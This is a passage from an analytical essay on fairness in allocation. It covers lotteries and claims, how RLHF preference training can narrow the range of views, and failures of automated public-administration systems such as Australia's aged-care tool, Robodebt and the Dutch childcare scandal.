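An official who maximises the total is indifferent between giving Ana the kidney and tossing a coin between her and Ben. Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that the toss is better, because it gives Ben a fair chance. He was attacking a premise of Harsanyi's theorem, that society's preferences satisfy the expected-utility axioms. If society is indifferent between Ana getting the kidney and Ben getting it, the independence axiom requires it to remain indifferent when each outcome is mixed with an equal chance that Ana gets it. It must then be indifferent between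 the first mixture, which gives Ana the kidney for certain, and the second, which is the coin toss.

A maximiser can allow officials to break ties with the toss because it doesn't lower the total, but it doesn't raise the total either, so maximising gives them no reason to use it. Broome has suggested counting unfairness as a harm to the person who suffers it. Ana getting the kidney after a fair toss is then a better outcome than Ana getting it without one, and this ranking is consistent with the axioms. The objective must then include how the official made the decision as well as who got the kidney.

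Another objection is that the official would never be able to stop tossing. If a toss is better than simply giving Ben the kidney, it is apparently still better after he wins, so the official should toss again. Diamond's supporters can answer that Ana has already had her fair chance, and a second toss would take away what Ben has fairly won.

### Lotteries when claims are unequal

Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) argue in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* for using lotteries well beyond exact ties. They rely on Broome's notion of a *claim*, a reason of fairness for giving something to a particular person. Need, merit and desert can all support claims. When there is not enough for everyone, a person with a stronger claim should have a better chance, but someone with a slightly weaker claim should still have some chance.

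Suppose the home-care clients compete for one place in a residential home, and the strength of each client's claim matches their benefit figure, which is 1.0 for Ana and Ben, 0.9 for Cai and 0.4 for Dee. A lottery weighted by these figures, which add up to 3.3, gives Ana and Ben a 30% chance each, Cai 27% and Dee 12%. The average benefit is 0.9, compared with 1.0 if the place always goes to Ana or Ben. The lottery lowers the average benefit by 10%, and someone who favours maximising benefit will ask why the clients should accept that loss.

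One answer is that lotteries spread repeated losses across more people. Suppose ten employers each interview 25 of the same 100 equally qualified applicants. If they all use the same ranking, 75 people get no interview, but if each employer draws names independently at random, only about six do.

Jain and colleagues also argue that a fixed ranking treats uncertain scores as though they were certain. In a standard dataset on incomes, 95% of people have a recorded description that fits both high and low earners. But a maximiser would still choose the highest estimate, because that gives the largest expected total. Uncertainty supports a lottery only if people with uncertain claims are owed a chance, or if officials would learn something useful from the results.

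Critics of Broome object that nobody can calculate how strong a claim is. Jain and colleagues reply that every method of allocation faces this difficulty, including adding up benefits. That is largely true, but a weighted lottery needs more precise figures than a ranking does. Officials can rank Ana above Dee if they know only that Ana's claim is stronger, but they can't set the two women's chances in a lottery without knowing how much stronger it is.

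A lottery is also the wrong response to some complaints. Broome distinguishes claims from rights, and rights directly determine what officials must do. If a statute entitles Dee to help with washing and eating, a 12% chance of getting that help does not give her what she is owed.

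## Whether training on pooled preferences narrows the range of views

A weighted lottery gives people with weaker claims some chance. A chatbot could do the same for unpopular answers by giving each answer about as often as people prefer it. But the usual method of training chatbots can make them give a slightly more popular answer almost every time.

*Preference training* adjusts a language model to score well on a reward learned from many people's choices between answers. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Because preference training turns many people's judgements into one number, critics worry that minority views are lost.

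### From comparisons to a reward

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual steps for training a language model on people's preferences. Engineers take a model that has learned to predict text and train it further on good example answers. The resulting model writes pairs of answers to many questions, and people pick the answer they prefer in each pair. Engineers then fit a *reward model*, a program that scores each answer, so that the gap between two scores predicts how often people choose one answer over the other. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers get a high average score.

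A language model trained on reward alone may learn to exploit flaws in the reward model. Engineers therefore subtract a penalty from the reward when the language model moves away from the starting model. They multiply the penalty by a weight, which sets how strongly it discourages this change.

In the standard formula, the odds that people choose A over B are *e* raised to the difference in reward. If 60% choose A, the odds are 1.5 to 1 and A's reward is 0.405 higher. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives what the best possible model then does. At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one answer to another cannot improve the result, and it follows that

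chance of an answer ∝ its starting chance × *e*^(reward ÷ weight).

Suppose the starting model gives A and B equally often. With a weight of 1, the odds of A are 1.5 to 1, so the trained model gives A 60% of the time, matching people's preferences. A weight of 0.1 multiplies the reward difference by ten, so the odds become 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, and the model gives A 98% of the time.

| Weight of the pull | Chance of A if it starts at 50% | Chance of A if it starts at 10% |
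|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 86% |
| No pull | 100% | 100% |

With no pull towards the starting model, the trained model gives the majority's answer every time, even if the majority is only 51%. A strong pull does not reliably protect minorities either, because it preserves whatever imbalance the starting model had. In the last column, with a pull of weight 1, the model gives the majority's answer 14% of the time.

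Xiao and colleagues use the term *preference collapse* for the extreme case, in which the model ignores one side's preference almost completely. They tested two small models and found that the starting model often strongly favoured one of two answers it had written. They suspect length is partly responsible, since a long answer's probability is the product of many words' probabilities. If so, the result is weak evidence about opinions, because a long answer and a short one may express the same view.

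*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the loss of variety to maximising average reward. If several answers are equally good, a model that always gives the same one scores as well as a model that varies among them, so the reward does nothing to preserve variety. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) gives the same explanation and proposes a training method that aims for varied answers as well as good ones.

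Losing a minority answer matters when people reasonably disagree or need different things. But if 60% of people choose the correct answer to a sum, a good model should give that answer every time.

### The voting rule nobody chose

With three or more answers, preference training can also put an unexpected answer first. Suppose 60% of people rank three answers in the order A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. The table shows how many people prefer each answer to each of the others.

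| | Over A | Over B | Over C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| **B** | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| **C** | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that with unlimited data and every pair compared equally often, the learned reward ranks answers by this average, which gives the same order as the Borda count. B therefore comes first, although a majority prefers A to either alternative. If the three answers start out equally likely and the pull has a weight of 0.1, the trained model gives B about 95% of the time and A about 5%.

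Engineers adopted the formula to fit noisy comparisons, and nobody chose the Borda count as a fair way to settle disagreements. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that every objective of this kind contains a collective decision rule, whether or not the designers intended one.

An advantage of the Borda count in the example is that it picks an answer that nobody ranks last and that the minority likes best. A rule that chose A would suit the majority better but would leave just as little variety, because with a weak pull the model will mostly give whichever answer has the highest reward.

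A more serious weakness is that a third option can decide which of two others wins. This was also true of the clients' vote on objectives. If the starting model had never written C, A would have beaten B by 60% to 40%. People can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If the 60% pretended to prefer C to B, the averages would be 60% for A, 50% for C and 40% for B, so A would win. The comparison with voting has limits, though. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* cites Dai and Fleisig's point that an election has a fixed list of candidates, whereas a language model can write a vast range of answers and changes as engineers collect data.

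Comparisons also leave out how much an answer matters to each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. If 80 users each lose 1 unit of benefit from reading about the grant and 20 each gain 20 units, mentioning it produces a net gain of 320 units. But 80% of the comparisons favor leaving it out, so training makes the chatbot less likely to mention it.

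The researchers proved that no method that uses only comparisons can always recover the ranking by average benefit, which should trouble utilitarians as much as pluralists. But they also warn that a system that gave full weight to strong feelings could end up serving the people with the most extreme preferences.

### Before and after training

Researchers usually test for narrowing by comparing base models with their post-trained versions. Post-training includes more than preference training, so these comparisons cannot isolate the effect of pooling preferences.

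Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, gave models multiple-choice questions from international opinion surveys and a personality test, then measured the distance between the models' distribution of answers and people's. A distance of 0 means the two match. For one version of Meta's Llama 2, the distance from American respondents was 0.37 before post-training and 0.53 after, both larger than the 0.26 between American and Japanese respondents. Post-training increased the distance in 23 of the 24 reported comparisons. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may differ.

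*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) found a similar loss of variety in stories. It asked the base and post-trained versions of eight Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models for stories that begin "Once upon a time". The post-trained versions' stories varied much less in meaning. Under most ways of prompting, stories from the larger post-trained models varied less than those from the smaller ones.

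The loss of variety depends on the training data as well as the method. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compared 13 versions of Olmo 3, an open model whose developers publish its intermediate training stages, on 15 tasks. The same method reduced variety by different amounts depending on the earlier training data. That suggests engineers could prevent some of the loss while still training on a single reward.

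### The dispute over the "Artificial Hivemind"

If every company's chatbot gives the same few answers, people cannot get a wider range of views by switching to another. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested for this similarity in more than 70 models, using 100 open-ended requests that resembled real users' questions. Each model answered each request 50 times, and a program scored how similar the answers were in meaning.

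For the 25 models described in detail, a single model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Random pairs of answers scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Answers from different models were also alike, with average similarities from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a motto for a page about success and wealth, two Qwen models gave the same answer, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

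Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that random pairs are too easy a standard, because two answers to the same request share a topic and a format even when their ideas differ. When they compared answers that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, 20% to 32% of pairs still scored above 0.8. In the original study, 61% of same-request pairs scored above 0.8, under a setting meant to increase variety. The fairer comparison therefore still shows some convergence, but much less than the original standard suggests.

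Schaeffer's team also re-examined the study's best-known example, in which Jiang and colleagues reported that metaphors about time fell into two visible groups, a large one about rivers and a smaller one about weavers. Among 2,150 of the original study's answers, 90% compared time to a river, 3% compared it to weaving, and the rest used many rarer images. One idea clearly dominated, but the answers did not form two groups.

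Neither study shows that models are less varied than people. Writers have compared time to a river since antiquity, so a model that keeps doing so may be imitating them. Schaeffer's team tried to collect human answers for comparison, but gave up because they suspected language models had written most of the submissions.

Changing the wording of prompts can help. When the team asked for startling imagery, or told models to avoid the metaphor most models would choose, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that a labelling program could classify, but the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly. Companies could add such instructions themselves, so users would not need to know about them.

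Metaphors and mottos are also a poor guide to moral or political views, and neither study compared models before and after preference training. Jiang and colleagues leave the cause open. Their ratings data bear more directly on disagreement. Twenty-five people judged each answer or pair of answers, and reward models matched the average judgement less well where people disagreed. Reward models may handle contested questions badly. But if divided opinions produce averages close to the middle of the scale, the match would probably weaken anyway, because there is less variation to predict.

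Some apparent narrowing may give each reader more views. Suppose a base model answers a moral question "yes" half the time and "no" half the time, while the trained model always presents both sides. Its answers are all alike, but each reader sees two positions instead of one. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) allows for this by sorting answers into "yes", "no" and "both". *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports the view that ordinary training is compatible with presenting several perspectives, because longer answers typically include a few. Sorensen and colleagues are less confident, because people tend to prefer assertive answers and training may reward models for taking a side.

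### Posts that one classifier removes and another allows

Automated systems can also narrow debate by removing people's posts. *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation* (2024) studies classifiers that label posts as toxic, which platforms may use to decide whether to delete a post, block it in some countries or close an account. These classifiers show predictive multiplicity, so a choice as trivial as the random seed can change whether a post is labelled toxic.

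Suppose two equally accurate classifiers disagree about 1% of posts. On a platform with 100 million posts a day, the choice between them determines what happens to a million posts daily. If the platform removes one of these posts, the user may try to work out which words broke the rules, when the only explanation is that the platform happened to use one classifier and not the other. The paper treats this as a threat to free expression and fair procedure, and as a possible source of discrimination.

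Random removals narrow the range of views if unstable verdicts are concentrated on particular dialects or topics, but not if the removals affect all views equally. Such concentration is plausible, because estimates in the study of home loans were less stable for people with unusual descriptions.

A majority vote of many classifiers would make verdicts more consistent but keep the mistakes the raters share, such as misreading a minority's slang. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that communities that face extra harassment could have moderation based on a "jury" that includes their own members, which would change whose standard applies.

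### When people adopt the metric's values

Pooling preferences assumes that people form their values independently of the system that measures them. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen doubts that they always do. *Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) describes John and Shelley, a couple who took a long European holiday with friends. They refused to go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and cancelled dinners when they had not reached their daily Fitbit goal. Nguyen guesses that they never consciously decided that steps mattered more than friends or music.

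*Value capture* happens when someone with rich and subtle values enters a setting that offers a simplified version of them, usually a number, and that version comes to dominate their reasoning. Nguyen's other examples include citation rates, school rankings and "likes". He thinks we are vulnerable to this because clear numbers have an advantage both in our own thinking and when we justify ourselves to others. A caseworker can more easily tell a manager that admissions fell by 8% than explain that a client seems less frightened.

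Nguyen objects that people who adopt a metric in this way stop adjusting their values to fit their own experience, and so take them "off the rack". The abstract of one of his talks, Ohio State University's *Department Colloquium Professor C. Thi Nguyen*, adds that the metrics usually serve an outside interest, such as an institution's need to manage people.

This could make a bad objective look legitimate. Suppose the home-care agency rewards staff for avoiding admissions, and years later asks them what good care means. If they now think it means avoiding admissions, their answers will support the existing objective, and so will a model trained on their preferences. A vote would not reveal the problem, because the staff's views would have narrowed before anyone voted.

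The Fitbit story illustrates how value capture works but does not show how common it is. Adopting a simple measure can also be sensible, as when someone with a heart condition decides to count steps. Nguyen's objection is strongest when people have stopped asking whether the number still serves its purpose.

### Three forms of pluralism

Sorensen and colleagues describe three ways a model could represent people who disagree. The table applies them to the question of whether assisted dying should be legal, assuming 60% of the population say yes.

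| Form | What the model does | Main difficulties |
|---|---|---|
| *Overton pluralism* | Presents all the reasonable positions in one answer | Someone must define "reasonable", and weak positions may get undeserved space |
| *Steerable pluralism* | Answers from a perspective the user requests, such as a Catholic one | Someone must decide which perspectives to allow, and the model may reduce groups to stereotypes |
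| *Distributional pluralism* | Says yes in 60% of conversations and no in 40% | Someone must choose the population, and common but harmful opinions appear often |

The first form is named after the "Overton window", the range of policies the public considers acceptable. This form suits a person who wants advice, because they see the alternatives and can weigh them. Distributional pluralism suits a researcher who uses a model to simulate a survey. It would serve someone seeking advice poorly, because each conversation would present one side without mentioning the other.

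Xiao and colleagues' remedy, *preference matching*, aims at this proportional result by replacing the pull towards the starting model with a bonus for variety. A 60% preference then produces a 60% chance, whatever the starting odds. To keep the model from writing nonsense, the practical version applies the bonus only to answers that are reasonably likely under the starting model. In tests on two small models, the method reduced the mismatch with the reward model's preferences by 29% and 41%. But the target is still a reward fitted to pooled comparisons, so the method cannot recover what those comparisons left out.

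### Keeping groups apart

Engineers can avoid some of that loss by modelling people or groups separately. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* describes personal reward models and group preference optimisation, both of which need only a little information about the user or group. In the college example, a chatbot that knew a student's family income could mention the Pell Grant when it would help. But the student would have to disclose that income, and a chatbot that guessed it from a postcode might be wrong.

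Another approach, Modular Pluralism, combines a general model with models trained on particular communities. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this requires another model to summarise the results, and proposes training one small model to present several viewpoints on its own.

Siththaranjan and colleagues keep one model but train it to learn a range of possible rewards for each answer. Engineers can treat a wide range as a sign that people may disagree or may have judged by different standards. The researchers tested this on data in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher on 25% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot. Scoring answers by the bottom of their range reduced this to 13% for one version of the method, while accuracy at judging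 helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. This caution works well when one standard is safety, but on a moral question it could lead a model to avoid every answer that some group dislikes.

Proposals from social choice theory make the rule for combining people's judgements explicit. In Sorensen and colleagues' jury approach, engineers estimate how each member of a chosen group would score an answer, then combine the scores with a formula they select openly. Suppose three jurors give one answer scores of 9, 9 and 1, and another answer scores of 6, 6 and 5. The first answer wins if the formula takes the average score, but the second wins if it takes the lowest.

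| Rule | First answer | Second answer | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 6.3 | 5.7 | First |
| Cube root of the three scores multiplied together | 4.3 | 5.6 | Second |
| Lowest score | 1 | 5 | Second |

The formula can be adjusted from the utilitarian average to a rule that depends only on the least satisfied juror. People can debate which setting to use, which they could hardly do when the Borda count was hidden inside a fitting procedure. But the jurors' scores may not be comparable, and somebody has to select the jury. The model also maximises a single number, so a better rule may lead to a fairer answer without widening the range of answers.

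### Systems that decide about people

Most of this evidence concerns chatbots and story-writing. In the hiring study by Bone and colleagues, which is closer to decisions about people, post-training made ten models exclude more of the same applicants. But the study did not separate the effect of preference training from that of the rest of post-training.

*Whose Alignment?* (2026) examines whether language models that make decisions for organisations apply the organisation's policy or merely reach similar results. In one area of work, models that differed greatly in how well they followed the policy were about equally accurate. A home-care agency could therefore buy a model that usually agrees with its caseworkers without noticing that the model gives pain much less weight than they do. The difference would show up in unusual cases like Dee's.

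If 60% of caseworkers would approve a certain kind of application, a distributionally pluralistic model would approve 60% of such applications at random, so people in the same position would get different results. *Whose Alignment?* favours something closer to steerable pluralism, in which each organisation's model follows that organisation's own policy. Two agencies could then have different priorities while each treated its own clients consistently.

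The Borda result applies to any reward fitted to comparisons in this way, including outside chat. If the home-care agency learned its objective by asking caseworkers to choose between pairs of care plans, the winning plan could depend on which other plans were on the list. Dee's need could also be given too little weight, as the low-income students' need was, if most comparisons came from people who seldom see clients like her. She could not get more hours by rephrasing her application, whereas a student who gets an unhelpful answer from a chatbot can ask directly about financial aid.

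## What failures in public administration show about the cause

When a government wrongly refuses someone care or accuses them of fraud, they often have nowhere else to go. Several of the most notorious automated systems behind such scandals applied fixed rules and did not maximise or minimise anything. Critics cite several of these scandals as proof that governing by algorithm is dangerous, but the fixed-rule cases are weak evidence against single-objective systems in particular.

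A public system can do harm because it pursues a bad objective, applies a wrong or unlawful rule, or relies on bad data. It can also do harm because no official can correct its results, or because somebody profits from its mistakes. Several of these causes may occur together. To separate them, it helps to imagine changing one and ask how much of the harm would remain.

### How Australia's home-care tool sets funding

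Australia's Support at Home program, which began in November 2025, pays for services that help older people stay out of nursing homes. An assessor interviews each applicant and enters the answers into a digital questionnaire, the Integrated Assessment Tool. An algorithm then assigns the person to one of eight classifications for ongoing care, each with its own quarterly budget (Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, *Support at Home program*, 2025). The budgets total A$10,731 a year at the lowest level and A$78,106 at the highest, according to Hindustan Times' *Australia's aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone's listening*. A one-level error can change a person's annual funding by A$5,300 to A$20,000.

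The algorithm applies a points system set out in the Aged Care Rules 2025 and does not look for the division of money that does the most good. The Australian National Audit Office calls it "rules-based" in *Aged care single assessment system*, and HelloCare (2025) reports that the department denies it is artificial intelligence for that reason.

The rules still rank some needs above others. The Inspector-General of Aged Care, who monitors the system, objects in *Inquiry into the Support at Home Program* (2026) that the algorithm considers physical ability before cognition. A woman with dementia who can physically wash and dress, but not safely on her own, may count as independent and get a low budget. This resembles the lexical method of ranking objectives, so the pluralist's complaint about imposing one ranking of values applies to some fixed rules as well.

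Nobody seems to have checked whether the budgets meet people's needs. According to Hindustan Times, the best way to design such a tool is to assess many people, record the services they receive and find out which services lead to good results. The designers instead asked experts to estimate how much support a person with each set of answers would need. The questionnaire also combines 11 separate assessment tools, each with its own errors.

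A second algorithm decides how soon people get their funding. The Inspector-General of Aged Care lists the points it uses.

| Circumstance | Points |
|---|---|
| Urgently needs home support services | 2 |
| Lives alone | 1 |
| Has a cognitive impairment | 1 |
| Is Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander | 1 |
| Is homeless or at risk of homelessness | 1 |
| Has waited over six months and lives in a remote area or small rural town | 1 |

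People need 5 points for "urgent" priority, 4 for "high" and 2 or 3 for "medium". Everyone else is "standard". A man with dementia who lives alone and urgently needs help at home gets 4 points, so the algorithm does not class him as urgent. At the end of 2025, only 129 of the 131,366 people in the queue, about one in a thousand, had urgent priority. The target wait for urgent cases is one month, while the estimated wait is six to seven months for medium priority and seven to eight for standard.

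In June 2026 the government amended the rules to give 5 points to anyone with motor neurone disease, which can progress very quickly. This was a sensible correction, but people with other illnesses that progress just as fast still have to collect points in the usual way. The amendment fits Johnson and Zhang's account of how welfare rules gain extra categories.

### Why assessors could not change the result

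Guidance from May 2025 indicated that assessors would be able to accept or adjust the tool's results, and HelloCare reports that the software included buttons for this. The government then removed the power so that thousands of people would get consistent results. Hindustan Times reports that it did so against expert advice. Lynda Henderson, who helped design the tool, said she felt "fury" that it had become a prescriptive algorithm.

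Assessors still collect the information and help prepare the care plan. But the law does not let them replace the automated decision on eligibility, funding or priority, even when they think it clinically inappropriate (Socialmag, *Aide à domicile*, 2026). Applicants can ask for a review, and some 800 have done so. Many do not know how their answers led to their score, which makes it hard to say what went wrong.

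The government's reason deserves some weight, because assessors who could change results might be as inconsistent as the insurance underwriters. But removing the override makes only part of the process consistent, because two assessors may still record different answers for the same person, and the algorithm will then give different results. The Inspector-General of Aged Care is particularly worried about assessments by telephone. Many assessors believe that older people understate how much help they need, and an assessor on the phone cannot watch someone try to climb the stairs.

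In one case she describes, a person with a longstanding disability and very unsuitable housing had only a telephone assessment, which missed important mobility needs. The person's condition worsened and they went into hospital. Bad data caused at least part of that failure, and a better formula applied to the same answers might not have prevented it.

### The Ombudsman's report

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, reported on 26 October 2026 that the department had administered the system unreasonably, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). Public information did not adequately explain how answers produced results. The department had published details of the funding algorithm on 6 October, but the Ombudsman could not yet tell whether outside experts could use them to reproduce people's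 results.

The department defended the algorithm by citing 22,000 trials of the questions in 2023 and more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25. The Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, replied that the trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. The department had also failed to check that all assessors had the required clinical qualifications, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*, which relays the Guardian's coverage. Anderson concluded that a reasonable person would "lack confidence that the system is in fact fair and consistent", as quoted in Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*.

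His investigation did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or measure how often they were wrong. The report is therefore good evidence of poor administration, but it cannot show how many people have too little funding. Individual complaints show what can happen. One family said their mother, who had a progressive neurological disease, faced a wait of ten to eleven months despite considerable needs. As Socialmag notes, one such account is not a statistical evaluation.

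The Ombudsman made ten recommendations, including legislation to let decision-makers substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests. The department only "noted" this recommendation and pointed to a narrower route for escalating complex cases. The government expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027. It has also ordered an independent review of both algorithms, due to report in the first half of 2027.

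In July the Senate passed a private member's bill to return decisions about support levels to human assessors, though both houses must pass a bill for it to become law. In November a Senate committee issued an interim report with 19 recommendations, according to HeadTopics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*. The committee urged the government to change the law so that clinicians could override the algorithms during an assessment, without referring the case to the department. It also asked for a review of the fees that older people pay towards their care.

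### What an override would leave unchanged

An override could correct some people's classifications, but it would not increase the amount of care available. In March 2026, 100,191 people were waiting for an ongoing place, and another 53,718 had an interim offer worth 60% of their full funding. The Inspector-General of Aged Care cites official figures showing a median of 347 days between applying and starting ongoing services. If assessors moved more people into higher classifications and the budget stayed the same, others would wait longer, just as Cai loses hours when the agency guarantees Dee's.

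She also thinks the program's design serves to ration care and limit public spending. That is plausible, since a strict urgency test reduces the number of people to whom the government owes a quick response. But the budget may not be the only limit. HeadTopics reports an MP's claim that the government underspent by A$1.4 billion in the last financial year. The minister blamed care providers' limited capacity.

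Someone who favours governing by a single objective could use this case to argue for more optimisation. A year in a nursing home costs taxpayers about A$123,000 per person, compared with around A$30,000 for support at home. The Inspector-General wants the government to commission studies of which kinds of care do most to keep people independent, and to spend more on those. A planner who maximised the time people could live at home would need the same estimates and might fund early help more generously than the present rules.

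The difference of A$93,000 overstates the likely savings, because people in nursing homes usually need more care than people who live at home. A planner who cared only about avoiding nursing homes could neglect Dee's pain, as could one who counted only hospital admissions.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, the tax authority paid parents childcare benefit in advance and checked their claims later. Parents had to pay part of the cost of childcare themselves. For years, if a family could not prove it had paid its full share, officials reclaimed the benefit for the whole year.

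Suppose a year of childcare costs €12,000, of which the state pays €10,000 and the parents owe €2,000. The parents can prove payments of only €11,500. Under a proportional rule, they would be entitled to the same share of the proven cost, €9,583, and would have to repay €417. Under the all-or-nothing rule, they had to repay €10,000.

Officials treated this rule as a requirement of the law. The Council of State, the country's highest court for such disputes, accepted their reading until October 2019, when it ruled that they could take proportionality into account. Officials also accused many parents of intent or gross negligence and refused them standard repayment plans. A parliamentary inquiry's December 2020 report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), blamed ministers, parliament and the courts as well as the tax authority. The government resigned the following month.

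The tax authority also used a model trained on past claims to estimate how likely a new claim was to be wrong, and staff examined the claims with the highest scores. The model considered whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and the Dutch Data Protection Authority found in 2020 that this was unlawful and discriminatory. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), staff did not learn why a claim's score was high, so they could not tell whether nationality had contributed.

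The objective is partly to blame here. Engineers who train a model only to predict errors have no reason to leave out nationality if it improves predictions on past records, even when those records reflect whom officials chose to investigate. A constraint against using nationality would have removed the most direct form of discrimination, although other facts about people can partly indicate their nationality.

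The recovery rule caused most of the financial damage, while the model affected who was likely to suffer it. If the tax authority had picked claims to check at random, it would not have singled out foreign nationals through the model, but a family with a €500 gap in its receipts would still have owed €10,000. If it had kept the model and reclaimed money in proportion to the gap, it would still have discriminated, but far fewer families would have faced ruinous debts.

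Some victims were chosen by people rather than by the model. In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised officials for their treatment of 232 families, whom they had decided to pursue as a group and whose benefits they had stopped because of suspicions about a childminding agency. Amnesty also describes a financial incentive, because the tax authority was under pressure to recover enough money to cover the cost of its anti-fraud work. Money that families paid in response to wrongful demands counted towards that goal as much as money from justified ones.

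### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model

Amsterdam knew about the childcare scandal when it developed Smart Check, a model for selecting welfare applications for closer review. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw* investigated the project in 2025 with the city's cooperation. The city wanted fewer and better-targeted investigations. It chose a type of model that shows how much each fact adds to a score, and left out nationality, gender and age. It also consulted outside experts and a council representing welfare recipients, which opposed the project.

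Engineers trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. When they tested it for bias, they found that it wrongly flagged some groups more often than others, although it had no direct information about nationality or gender.

| Stage | Who was more likely to get a wrongful flag |
|---|---|
| First version, on past cases | People without Dutch nationality, and men |
| After correction, on past cases | The nationality gap was much smaller |
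| Live pilot in 2023 | People with Dutch nationality, and women |

The engineers made the correction by changing how much each past case counted in training. Suppose 40 of 100 past investigations were of foreign nationals, and investigators found a problem in 50 of the 100, including 30 of those involving foreign nationals. If nationality and problems were unrelated, we would expect 20 of the 50 problem cases to involve foreign nationals. The engineers could therefore count each of the 30 foreign problem cases as two-thirds of a case, and each of the 20 Dutch problem cases as one and a half. A model trained on the reweighted cases is less likely to treat facts associated with foreign nationality as signs of a problem.

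This worked on old records but not in the pilot, where the bias was in the opposite direction. New applicants may have differed from the people the city had investigated before, which is one of the seven flaws that Wang and colleagues describe. The pilot lasted only about three months, so chance may also explain part of the reversal. The model also didn't target investigations better, as the city had wanted, and Amsterdam ended the project in November 2023.

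Smart Check is better evidence about prediction than the childcare scandal is, because the city was careful and had no all-or-nothing rule that could obscure the effect of prediction. It shows that good intentions, a readable model and a correction for bias may not be enough to produce equal error rates in practice, though it does not show that such a model always fails. The city compared only some groups on some measures, and equal rates of wrongful flags would not have resolved the council's more basic objection to treating people who ask for help as suspects.

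The harm was small because human investigators still decided what to do about each flag and the city measured its results before relying on them. An agency that had put the corrected model straight into full use would have believed it had solved the problem.

### Two rules about income

Australia's Robodebt scheme issued welfare debts from 2015 to 2019 by comparing the income people had reported to the welfare agency with their tax records. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax records often gave only a yearly figure. The scheme divided that figure by 26 and treated the average as what the person had earned each fortnight.

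Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half. She truthfully reports no income while on benefits. Her yearly income is A$26,000, so the formula treats her as earning A$1,000 every fortnight, which makes it look as if she hid A$13,000. Unless she can find old payslips to prove otherwise, she may receive a debt notice for money she does not owe.

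This calculation does not maximise or predict anything. The result could be wrong even when the tax data was accurate, because a yearly total does not show when someone earned the money. Staff had previously made further enquiries before relying on an average, but the government removed much of that work, expecting to save more than a billion dollars. It claimed about A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people under the scheme before conceding in a 2019 court case that averaging alone was not a lawful basis for a debt. A royal commission condemned the scheme in 2023.

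The commission also recommended that governments explain automated decisions in plain language, publish the rules behind them and set up a body to audit them. According to EconoTimes, the Ombudsman found in 2026 that the health department had not followed these recommendations for home care. Opposition spokeswoman Anne Ruston accused the government of ignoring the lessons of Robodebt. The comparison is fair about secrecy and the lack of correction, but a court found Robodebt's formula unlawful, whereas nobody has yet established how often the home-care algorithm is wrong.

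South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant pays a small monthly sum to adults with almost no income. The state introduced it in 2020 and used software to check applications against government databases and bank records. At the time of the court case, applicants had to apply online and have less than R624 a month. Any money paid into a person's bank account could count as income, so a man with no earnings who borrowed R700 from his sister could fail the test. He could not submit new evidence on appeal to explain the loan.

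In January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria ruled against much of this scheme, in a case brought by the Institute for Economic Justice and the campaign group #PayTheGrants. It rejected the online-only requirement, the broad definition of income and the limits on evidence in appeals. It also ordered the government to plan increases in the grant and the income limit. The government applied for leave to appeal.

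As with Robodebt, the problem was the written test that the software applied. A caseworker who followed the same definition of income would also have refused the man. The appeal rule then made the refusal final, although one conversation could have cleared up the mistake.

### Paying contractors from the savings

Medicare, the US health programme that mainly covers people over 65, began an experiment called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) in January 2026. In six states, private companies use artificial intelligence to help check whether certain treatments are justified before Medicare pays for them. These treatments include some nerve-stimulation implants, skin substitutes for wounds and a type of knee surgery.

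Medicare pays the companies a share of the spending they avert, adjusted for the quality of their work. If the share were 10%, a company would earn $2,000 for stopping an unnecessary $20,000 treatment and nothing for approving a necessary one. If it wrongly refused a necessary treatment costing the same and the doctor gave up, it could also earn $2,000. Medicare could take that reward away only if it detected the mistake through appeals or its quality checks.

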